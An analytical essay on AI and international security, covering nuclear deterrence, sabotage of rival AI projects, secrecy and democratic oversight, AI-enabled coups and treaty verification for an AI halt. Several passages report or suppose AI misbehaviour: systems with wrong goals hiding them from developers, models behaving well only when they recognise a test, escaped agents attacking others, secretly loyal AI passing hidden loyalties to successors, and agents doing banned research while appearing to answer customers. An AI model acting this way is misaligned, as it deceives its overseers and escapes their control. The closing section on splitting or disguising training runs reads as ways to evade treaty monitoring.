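These objections are strongest against missile strikes. Spying on AI companies is already common, and secret sabotage is a plausible next step for a worried government. Sabotage would probably slow a project, but a state determined to finish might accept the delays.

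### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

How desperate a rival would be depends partly on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that AI that undermined nuclear deterrence could give a state unrivalled power to dominate others. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the familiar possibilities that AI could expose submarines and missile launchers or enable a perfect missile shield.

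Fearon thinks none of these is likely to work. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of things could go wrong, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, so even a brilliant planner could not reliably estimate its chances. An invented example gives a sense of the difficulty. If a country has 100 separate nuclear launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37%. At 99.9% each, it is about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing a city or more. (This assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A flaw that disabled every launcher at once would be far more dangerous.)

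The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, choose its routes of attack at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defences. If sensors could track submarines throughout the oceans, the defender could move its submarines to a large inland lake, such as Superior or Baikal, where the attacker's submarine hunters could not follow.

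Fearon uses North Korea to show that greater wealth does little to overcome nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. He concludes that getting AGI first would not let a state conquer a nuclear power, however much richer it became. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival has less reason to attack an AI project, and the state running the project has less to gain from finishing first.

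He admits some exceptions. An AI that could control the minds of enemy commanders would defeat his countermeasures, though he considers this fanciful. AI might also improve the odds that a first strike would succeed, until the other side adapted. His argument concerns military advantage, so it does not cover loss of control, on which he says he has no considered view.

Fearon doubts whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They add that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could beat them. The analogy is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including Fearon's, but it is not evidence that deterrents would fail. Fearon's case looks strong for AI somewhat more capable than people, but it is harder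 to rely on for AI as far ahead of people as people are of gorillas.

### Why fear may be enough

Leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a weapon can lead to war even if the weapon doesn't work. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. If China thought American AI could find its missile launchers, it might put them on alert and give local commanders more freedom to fire. American officials might read this as preparation for an attack and raise their own forces' readiness, which would seem to confirm China's fear. Fearon also thinks nuclear war is more likely to result from mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned first strike.

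AI makes it easier for states to misjudge their relative strength, because it can't be counted the way missiles can. Two states could each enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning, perhaps because one didn't know that the other had already broken into its command systems. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to retaliate.

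RAND exercises offer a little evidence about how officials might react. Participants advised the US government on its response to a newly developed AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Advice given in an exercise may differ greatly from a real decision about war. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a separate RAND paper on preventive attack, points out that persuading leaders that AI will be enormously powerful may prepare them for the danger but also make them more willing to attack.

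Two contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could reduce the risk. Miles Brundage argues, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, since a secret crash programme would speed up the race without helping states judge their rivals' progress.

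### One decision, with numbers

Invented numbers can illustrate how a government might weigh an attack. Suppose it assigns a harm of 100 to each of three outcomes: being permanently overpowered, a rival losing control of superintelligence, and a major war. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival's project will end in one of the first two, the expected harm of waiting is 20.

In a hypothetical case, a government expects 20 units of harm from a rival's AI project and would suffer 100 units from a major war. A missile strike has a 50% chance of ending the threat and a 15% chance of causing a major war. It removes 10 units of expected harm and adds 15, so the government should not strike. Covert sabotage has a 20% chance of ending the threat and a 1% chance of causing a war. It removes 4 units and adds 1, so it is worth doing.

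| Chance of disaster (the rival's project overpowers the government or escapes control) | Net benefit of covert sabotage | Net benefit of a missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3 | −5 |
| 40% | +7 | +5 |
| 60% | +11 | +15 |

A missile strike becomes better than doing nothing when the chance of disaster passes 30%, and better than sabotage at about 47%. A government that made this calculation would therefore start with milder measures and escalate as it became more worried. The result depends heavily on how bad a war is assumed to be. If a major war counts as 300, a missile strike is worse than doing nothing until the chance of disaster reaches 90%.

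The same government could easily attack by mistake. Suppose that one project in ten is about to produce a dangerous superintelligence, and that spies see warning signs in 80% of those projects but also in 20% of the others. A project that shows the signs then has about a 31% chance of being dangerous. By the original figures, that is just enough to justify a missile strike, but more than two-thirds of these strikes would hit projects that posed no such threat.

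The alternatives to MAIM are meant to change these numbers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Mazarr combines resilience with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI. He also wants better intelligence and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. Resilience has a drawback if the rival mainly fears loss of control, because outsiders cannot stop a project that can survive any attack.

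### What secrecy changes

A secret project is harder to attack. The attacker may not know where all the chips are or who holds copies of the weights, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the attack worked. Suppose secrecy cuts the chance that a missile strike succeeds from 50% to 25%.

Secrecy could make escalation more or less likely. If the attack is covert, the victim can keep quiet about it and avoid public pressure to retaliate. A missile strike on a hidden site is more dangerous, especially if the site is on a military base, because the victim may think a general war has begun. Suppose the chance of a major war rises from 15% to 20% and the cost of a war stays at 100, although that could also rise if the project shares a site with nuclear forces. The rival should now strike only if it thinks the chance of disaster is above 80%, compared with 30% for the open project.

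Secrecy therefore protects the project as long as the rival's suspicions stay the same. But discovering a hidden project may raise them, because the rival will ask why it was hidden. The rival can't check how close the project is to success, and it may assume the worst about the owner's intentions. If its estimate of the chance of disaster jumps from 5% to 85%, a strike is worth the risk despite the poor odds of success. The same government would not have fired missiles at an open project it rated at 25%.

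A rival that discovers a project late also has less time to try anything short of an attack. It could complain, bargain or try sabotage first if it had watched an open project for three years, but if it learns of a secret project a month before it is due to finish, a missile strike may be the only option left.

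## What does secrecy do to safety and to democratic control?

A state could hide an AI project's model weights, its training methods, its systems' capabilities, and its existence. Almost everyone in the debate, including people who generally dislike secrecy, wants developers to keep the weights secret, but they disagree mostly about the other three.

### What secrecy protects

Stolen methods can be as valuable as stolen weights to a rival that is short of chips. If American researchers found a way to train the same model with half the compute, learning of it would help a Chinese developer as much as doubling its supply of chips. The method might fit on one page, which would make it harder to guard than a huge file of weights.

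Hiding what a system can do avoids alarming rivals, and in some models of a race, states take more safety risks when they know how close the other side is. Hiding the whole project might prevent a race, but only until a foreign spy discovers the project.

Secrecy also gives people time to fix weaknesses before criminals can use them. In the encryption episode of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods and even the dates of their discoveries while they and the government urged everyone to move to safer standards.

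Finding software flaws early is useful only if somebody fixes them, and that work often falls to outsiders. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that his Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after getting early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By late May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched only 97 of them. A secret project that found the same flaws would have to warn the people who maintain the software, and might reveal itself by doing so. An agency that also breaks into foreign computers has another reason to keep quiet, because it can use the flaws itself. The NSA reportedly used the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before it warned Microsoft.

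Sharing research with only a few outsiders can also cause false alarm. On 15 November 2026, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper in the chat channel of a small cryptography workshop at MIT and asked the group to share it only with close collaborators. The paper described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, but according to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA. Boards demanded to know whether their companies were safe, and security teams had few facts to give them. Anthropic published the work two weeks later.

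### Fewer people to catch a mistake

The review of the same paper shows what outsiders can add. A new panel of 21 cryptographers examined the paper, which some of them had seen before publication. They had no product to defend. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that they agreed with Anthropic that the attack did not threaten systems in use, but added that people should expect the attack to improve.

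Checking can take much longer than discovery. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* describes another Anthropic result from July, an improved attack on a weakened version of a standard cipher. Claude developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. At that rate, a secret project with 40 people checking its AI's work could keep up with about five such results a week. AI could do some of the checking, but the project would then be relying on systems while still trying to establish whether it could trust them.

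Small groups of excellent scientists can miss something important. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield about six megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the yield, but it added a great deal. The bomb yielded 15 megatons and spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists might have made the same mistake, but secrecy gave few of them the chance to catch it.

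A secret project can still let its own staff argue with one another. At Los Alamos, General Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held weekly meetings where scientists discussed one another's problems. This openness almost certainly improved the work, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, learn about far more than his own calculations. Strict compartments give spies less to steal, but they also make researchers rely on managers to learn what others have found.

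Warning signs can also come from outside the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. If a secret project's agents escaped, their victim might not know whom to contact. Officials can also keep bad news from the public without classifying it. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a US government exercise in breaking AI safeguards and says the government never published the results.

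### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and later founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. There is a good chance that somebody will train AGI before 2030.
2. The project's leaders will keep it secret for months and use it to automate their research. They will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and enemies who want to shut the project down.
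3. They will tell the president, because a president who is already involved will see a later whistleblower as a traitor.
4. AI will do much of the work, so only a few dozen people will check whether the systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group will decide which of their warnings to act on.
5. These people will probably approve a system whose goals are not the ones they intended.
6. Even if the system does have the intended goals, the few people who control it will have unprecedented power.

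The fifth step depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure. In most cases a faulty system does nothing to hide its fault, so developers notice and fix it. But a system with the wrong goals might try to stop them from noticing. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single failure of this second kind could be catastrophic. His rough estimates seem to give only a 15% chance that the system would be fully aligned, with goals its creators would endorse on reflection. The estimates add up to 95% and don't match the numbering of his own categories, so they mainly show that he is pessimistic.

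Someone who expects AI to be easier to control will find the fifth step less convincing. The researchers at Forethought, a small organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. (The two estimates measure different things, since a system could have slightly wrong goals without causing a catastrophe.)

The second step is also open to doubt. A commenter on the forum post *speculating on secret intelligence explosions 1* expects AI to speed up steadily, with many competitors, rather than jump ahead inside one isolated project. The public could then judge roughly what the secret system could do by looking at its competitors. This would help less if all of them hid their best models. Kokotajlo thought in 2025 that companies were already waiting three to nine months to announce new capabilities.

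He once opposed openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race almost as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out through spying. The belief about racing looks doubtful, since public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not racing to superintelligence, and an American announcement might persuade it to start. The belief about spying has more support. Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project through spies while most of Congress knew nothing about it. If Chinese intelligence would learn about an American project anyway, secrecy would mainly keep Americans from knowing about it.

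Other American companies are a harder problem for him. They probably cannot spy on one another as well as a foreign intelligence service can, so they might learn a good deal from an announcement even if Beijing learned nothing new from it.

Kokotajlo thinks openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of the models. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of spotting a particular flaw. Thirty reviewers would have a 45% chance of finding it, and 300 would have a chance above 99%. But reviewers who use the same methods tend to miss the same things. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ten thousand researchers could question it and all miss the problem. Openness would therefore help most with flaws that people already know how to look for.

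His essay is mainly about companies that bring in the White House. A state project would involve the president from the start, and its staff could go to prison for revealing classified information. His argument therefore applies more strongly to a secret government laboratory than to those companies.

### Taking power without many helpers

Seizing a country illegally has required help from thousands of people, some of whom may refuse. When Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

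*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways.

A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems trained only to obey him, and give the same order to a million copies.

Developers could also give an AI a secret loyalty. The system would appear to serve everyone and pass its tests, but would favour one person when it mattered. If AI also built the next generation of systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and a few people might eventually control the software in ministries, banks and drones.

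Finally, a few leaders could keep the best systems for themselves, giving them the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else had. They could use these systems to plan around the army, divide it or blackmail its commanders, so they would not need to replace it at once.

Secrecy makes it easier for a few leaders to use AI to seize power. Outsiders cannot object to a rule that the AI must obey those leaders completely if they have never read it, and they cannot look for hidden loyalties in a model they cannot test. They may not even know that leaders have exclusive access to something powerful. "AI-Enabled Coups", by Tom Davidson and others, recommends that developers keep records of how leaders use AI, have independent experts check it for secret loyalties, share powerful capabilities among several institutions, and train AI to refuse to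 help with coups.

This danger depends on AI that does not exist yet. A coup requires people to occupy buildings and make arrests, and until robots can do this, the plotters will need police officers and soldiers. Existing institutions would also have AI, though perhaps weaker AI. The argument is most persuasive for a period when AI has already replaced much of the state's staff. By then it would be late to add safeguards, because the people who would have to accept them might no longer need anyone's agreement.

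### One project or several

Aschenbrenner and others expect the leading American laboratories to merge into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merged project with several separate ones. It mainly concludes that nobody should be very confident either way, but it tentatively opposes merging because of the danger of concentrated power.

A single project would have more chips, money and staff than any one of several competing projects. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Customers would also have worse access to advanced AI, because a monopoly, unlike competing companies, does not have to sell good products cheaply. The project would also be closer to the White House, since a government can be deeply involved in one laboratory more easily than in five.

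Merging American developers into one project would reduce the pressure on them to cut corners against one another, though perhaps not by much, because teams within one project can race too and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, for example when a company publishes safety research to look more responsible than its rivals. The effect on the race with China is unclear. A merged project might build a longer lead and have more time to pause, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects and speed up.

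It is equally unclear whether merging AI projects into one would improve security. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can more easily use the government's best protection, but it also attracts more determined thieves. If it grew much larger than the separate projects combined, it could also have more employees and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks merging would probably stop weaker groups, such as terrorists, from stealing the weights, but might not stop China, which would try harder.

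One argument for merging projects is that each additional project is another chance to lose control of a dangerous system. If three projects each have an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. This is a reason to merge only if the merged project would be about as careful as the separate ones. Someone far more worried about loss of control than about dictatorship could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer a single project.

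The researchers would limit a single project's power by letting it train and test models but requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. They rightly question what would stop the project from ignoring these rules once it was powerful enough. Separate companies are a stronger check because they have to share their models to survive, but they can check one another only if they can see what the others are doing. Several classified projects, hidden from one another and working for the same president, would provide much less protection than one might expect from their number.

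### Has secret oversight worked at the NSA?

Supporters of a secret project can reply that overseers with security clearances would monitor it for the public. The NSA has had such overseers for about fifty years, and their record is mixed.

From 1945 to 1975, the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors received copies of most international telegrams that passed through three American companies. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the agency also used watch lists to pick out messages to, from or about Americans, including Martin Luther King and opponents of the Vietnam War. The public learned of this through a Senate committee led by Frank Church, which began work in 1975 after a newspaper exposed domestic spying by the CIA. Church warned that a government could use the agency's technology to impose total tyranny on Americans.

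Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a special surveillance court. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, it received roughly 34,000 requests, approved nearly all of them and rejected 11. These figures understate the court's scrutiny, because judges often made the government change requests before approving them.

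The bulk phone records programme was a harder test. From 2006, under orders from this court, phone companies gave the NSA records of who had called whom, when, and for how long, but not what they said, for a large share of all American calls. Analysts were supposed to search the records only with a number reasonably linked to terrorism.

In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. The agency had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the standard. A judge concluded that the safeguard had never worked properly. For several months the NSA needed the court's permission for almost every search. The overseers had found a serious violation and acted on it, but nearly three years after it began.

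They did much worse on whether the programme was legal. The law let the government collect records that were "relevant" to an investigation, and the court accepted that this could cover nearly everyone's records. More than a dozen of its judges renewed the programme over seven years. No lawyer argued against this reading, and the public did not know it existed. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was false but could not publicly explain why without revealing classified information.

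Ordinary courts could not help while the programme was secret. Two weeks before Clapper's testimony, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had spied on them. Snowden's leak in June 2013 included an order to the phone company Verizon, so the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection the following month.

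Some judges and officials had thought the programme lawful, including the trial judge whom the appeals court overruled. But in 2014 a government privacy board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Overseers working in secret had approved a programme of doubtful legality and little apparent value, and people with a reason to challenge it became involved only after it was disclosed.

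The record suggests that inspectors and judges working in secret can check whether an agency follows an existing rule, but they have been much less reliable at judging whether the rule makes sense. An AI project would mostly raise questions about what the rules should be, such as how much evidence of safety is enough, and would raise them quickly. If an agency expected to reach superintelligence within a year, taking three years to find a violation would be far too slow.

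### The case for taking the companies into public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist and longtime critic of the security services, thinks private control is the greater danger. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few unelected oligarchs. Some of their own researchers say the technology could kill everyone, yet they keep building it. Outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether to believe these warnings or dismiss them as advertising.

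Ackerman's example is a bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because other laws still apply below the threshold. But he has a point that a company should not set a threshold in which it has a large financial interest.

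In a second version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) adds that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take control. Both ideas would be hard to defend in court. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without Congress's approval. Public ownership would probably need a new law and a very large sum of money.

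Ackerman's democratic argument is stronger than his legal one. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and profits from a publicly owned system could go to everyone. But voters can judge only what they know about. If the government put the laboratories inside the NSA, the public would own them but see even less of their work than it does now. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state. Public ownership would address this objection only if the law also required the government to publish what the laboratories were doing.

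### Ways to reveal part of the work

In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht expects the US government to take tight control of frontier AI despite criticism. He fears this will hand the technology to the intelligence agencies or to capricious political appointees, so he looks for security measures that distribute some of the power. Several measures could reveal part of a secret project without exposing its model weights.

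| Measure | What it reveals | Who learns it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared outside reviewers | Models, test results and safety arguments | A few dozen experts | The project can choose friendly reviewers or ignore them |
| Reports to Congress | The project's existence, cost and serious incidents | Committee members and some staff | Members cannot tell voters |
| Published safety rules | What should make the project stop | Everyone | Outsiders cannot see whether it obeys |
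| Whistleblower protection | Whatever managers are hiding | An inspector general and Congress | Officials can delay a complaint |
| Disclosure of capabilities | What the systems can do | Everyone, including rivals | Rivals may speed up |

The Pentagon has long had cleared outside reviewers. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has studied secret military questions since 1960. In 2019 the Pentagon moved to end the group's contract, and another agency had to step in to keep it going. Reviewers of an AI project would be more independent if Congress appointed and paid them. They would also need direct access to the models, because the project's managers choose what goes into a briefing. The clearance process would still exclude many foreign researchers.

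Reports to Congress can reach very few people. The law lets a president tell only eight members about the most sensitive covert actions, and a president might try to treat an AI project the same way. A report is more useful if it has a deadline. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also describe a bill that would require reports on internal models that show, unprompted, that they can greatly speed up AI research. Congress would have to ensure that such laws covered a government laboratory as well as companies.

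If the project published its rules, the public would know in advance what it had promised to do, such as stop training if a model tries to copy itself to another computer. Publishing that rule would not reveal whether a model has tried. The crackdown on Anthropic in June 2026 shows what happens without such rules. The government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers because it saw no other way to comply in time. Krikorian complains that officials had published no threshold or technical finding, and that no independent body reviewed the decision. Outsiders could not tell who was right when Anthropic said officials had given it only a verbal account of a narrow way around its safeguards, and David Sacks, a Trump ally, said the company had refused to fix the problem.

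A whistleblower can reveal that a project is breaking its rules. Under a 1998 law, an employee of an intelligence agency can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks, until public pressure forced its release. Employees of a secret AI project would be safer if no official could block them from reporting directly to congressional committees. Kokotajlo would go further at companies and let employees criticise the official safety argument on social media without prior approval. A classified project could hardly allow that, but it could let employees include their dissent in its reports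 to Congress.

The most ambitious proposals would have developers tell the public what their systems can do. Kokotajlo suggests that once a developer's models pass a set score on agreed tests, the developer should publish the results of its best internal system and a safety case, which is a written argument for why the system is not endangering people. Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure over telling only the government, and think leading companies in the United States and China already know most of the relevant technical measures. They would still keep some breakthroughs secret, and they do not want the law to force companies to publish their science.

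Disclosing a capability can help a rival even when the method stays secret, because the rival learns that the capability is possible. A state project could reduce this risk by publishing broad capability levels instead of exact scores, or by waiting a few months to publish. If the delay were longer than the time between new systems, the public would learn about each system only after the project had replaced it.

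Kokotajlo would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model that a company uses internally. They could send the models questions but not copy the weights. If each researcher had a one in 1,000 chance of working for a foreign intelligence service, at least one almost certainly would. That spy could use a model's answers to train a weaker copy. There would therefore have to be limits on how much researchers could ask, and only a much smaller, cleared group could use a few especially dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens.

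## Could states agree to hold back, and could cheating be caught?

A rival government would want to see for itself that an American project had stopped, whatever the project's managers published. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2010) defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an arms control agreement. No set of checks makes cheating impossible, so negotiators try to make it expensive and likely to be detected. If the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, such checks could be enough, because each side would hold back once it was confident enough that the other would too.

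### Early arguments for restraint

Critics of proposals for governments to slow AI down used to argue that countries would compete too hard for regulation to work, just as countries had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how AI differs from the nuclear case. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties but would find it harder to agree on AI controls.

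They thought the gain was larger because an AI that could set off an intelligence explosion endangers every state as soon as someone develops it, through an accident or through the power it gives its owner. A new nuclear power is a more limited threat, since some states can deter it or have a nuclear ally.

Checking would be harder because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country. Punishment might also come too late. A state that builds forbidden missiles can face sanctions afterwards, but one that secretly sets off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. Inspectors would therefore have to catch the cheating before the project succeeds.

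Shulman and Armstrong were probably too pessimistic about monitoring computers. Frontier models turned out to need tens of thousands of specialised chips that very few factories can make, so inspectors could count the chips.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik thought governments would probably build AGI first, because the US military, if it was not already secretly ahead, would eventually confiscate the work from Google or Facebook. He worried that discussing an AI race could start one, but decided the risk was worth taking because governments that considered the problem decades in advance would see that they had time to negotiate. Two countries whose best models are seven months apart have much less time to do so.

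Tomasik quoted Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no arms agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted to pursue and could have achieved while the agreement lasted. If that is generally true, treaties mostly record decisions that governments have already made for other reasons. A treaty against superintelligence would then have to wait until leaders in Washington and Beijing no longer wanted to build it, which might happen if they came to expect to lose control of it.

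### What states could agree to

The simplest proposal is a halt that bars anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Companies could keep selling the models they already have.

Another proposal is for governments to pool their chips and researchers in one international laboratory and ban comparable work elsewhere. No member would need to fear coming second, and American and Chinese staff could watch each other at work. But the members would still have to search for hidden national projects, and one of them might copy the model weights and leave. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, object that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align superintelligence. They would consider a closely monitored joint project only as one of the conditions for ending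 a halt.

States could also agree to slow down without stopping. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work (80000_Hours, 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Companies would lose less than under a halt, but the two governments would have to keep agreeing on what pace was safe, and either could walk out each time they negotiated.

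An equal limit on compute would restrict the United States more than China, because American developers have far more chips and would have to leave more of them idle. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead. To agree to it, an American president would have to believe that the added safety was worth losing that lead.

### A draft treaty

Scher and his three co-authors work at MIRI, and their November 2025 draft is one of the most detailed designs for a halt. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twenty times that amount and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about four times, so nobody could train another model on either scale. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither.

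Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the treaty's monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the level it bans. A small group that secretly kept within the limit could therefore do some unapproved training, but would need years to do anything the treaty forbids outright.

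The draft also restricts research, because better methods would gradually make a limit on compute useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer alone, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven. Under the draft, approved training runs could use only known methods, perhaps from an official list, while developers of narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue their work.

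The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, and each could keep using its own intelligence services to check on the other. States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and then sanctions. If one kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to disrupting its project, using sabotage to enforce the agreement. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it when alignment research has a record of several years' success and experts agree that the methods work.

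The paper accepts that neither government is worried enough to sign the agreement, and proposes starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

One objection is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Proponents reply that superintelligence on the current path could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison is fair for someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is forty years away would be accepting surveillance of scientists now to prevent a distant danger.

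A second objection is that the draft is too lenient. It leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, so a government could expel the inspectors and start a huge training run the same day. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a government that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version because they think it is easier to accept, and they rely on other states to act quickly if one breaks the agreement.

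Timing may be the draft's most serious problem. It was designed for a halt that starts before AI can automate much of AI research. After that point, according to the draft, states would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. The draft lets data centres go on running existing models, so coding agents in a monitored data centre could do banned research while appearing to answer customers' questions. Inspections would have to be more intrusive the longer governments wait.

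### Finding a hidden project

A government might sign such a treaty and then cheat. Suppose it wants to finish a secret training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. That is roughly the size of the largest runs that outsiders had identified by 2025.

In a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, a chip running at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so the run needs about 145,000 chips. At the 2025 price they would cost around $4.5 billion. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, for a total of roughly 200 megawatts, enough to supply more than 150,000 American homes.

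The purchase of so many chips should be noticeable, since it is nearly three-quarters of the most that an American official thought Huawei could make in 2025. But smugglers have moved chips on a similar scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how poorly outsiders can count smuggled chips.

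An AI data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which infrared satellites can detect, and it needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment. Analysts would probably see the building but could mistake it for an ordinary commercial data centre, many of which are larger. A government could also try to disguise the site's power use by putting the chips beside an aluminium smelter, which may use more power than they do.

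Researchers dropping out of sight can also be a sign of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A lack of papers is a weaker clue now that frontier AI developers publish so little, but colleagues might still notice if a hundred people changed jobs and would not say where they had gone.

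Informers and hackers can learn what the chips are for, which a satellite cannot show. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the uranium-enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. A spy with access to a project's internal messages might learn its purpose, size and likely finishing date. But no treaty can guarantee such a source, because finding one depends on luck.

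The government can make all these signs fainter by changing the run:

| Version of the project | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days at one site | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| 300 days at one site | 48,000 | 68 megawatts |
| 100 days, split between ten sites | 14,500 | 20 megawatts |
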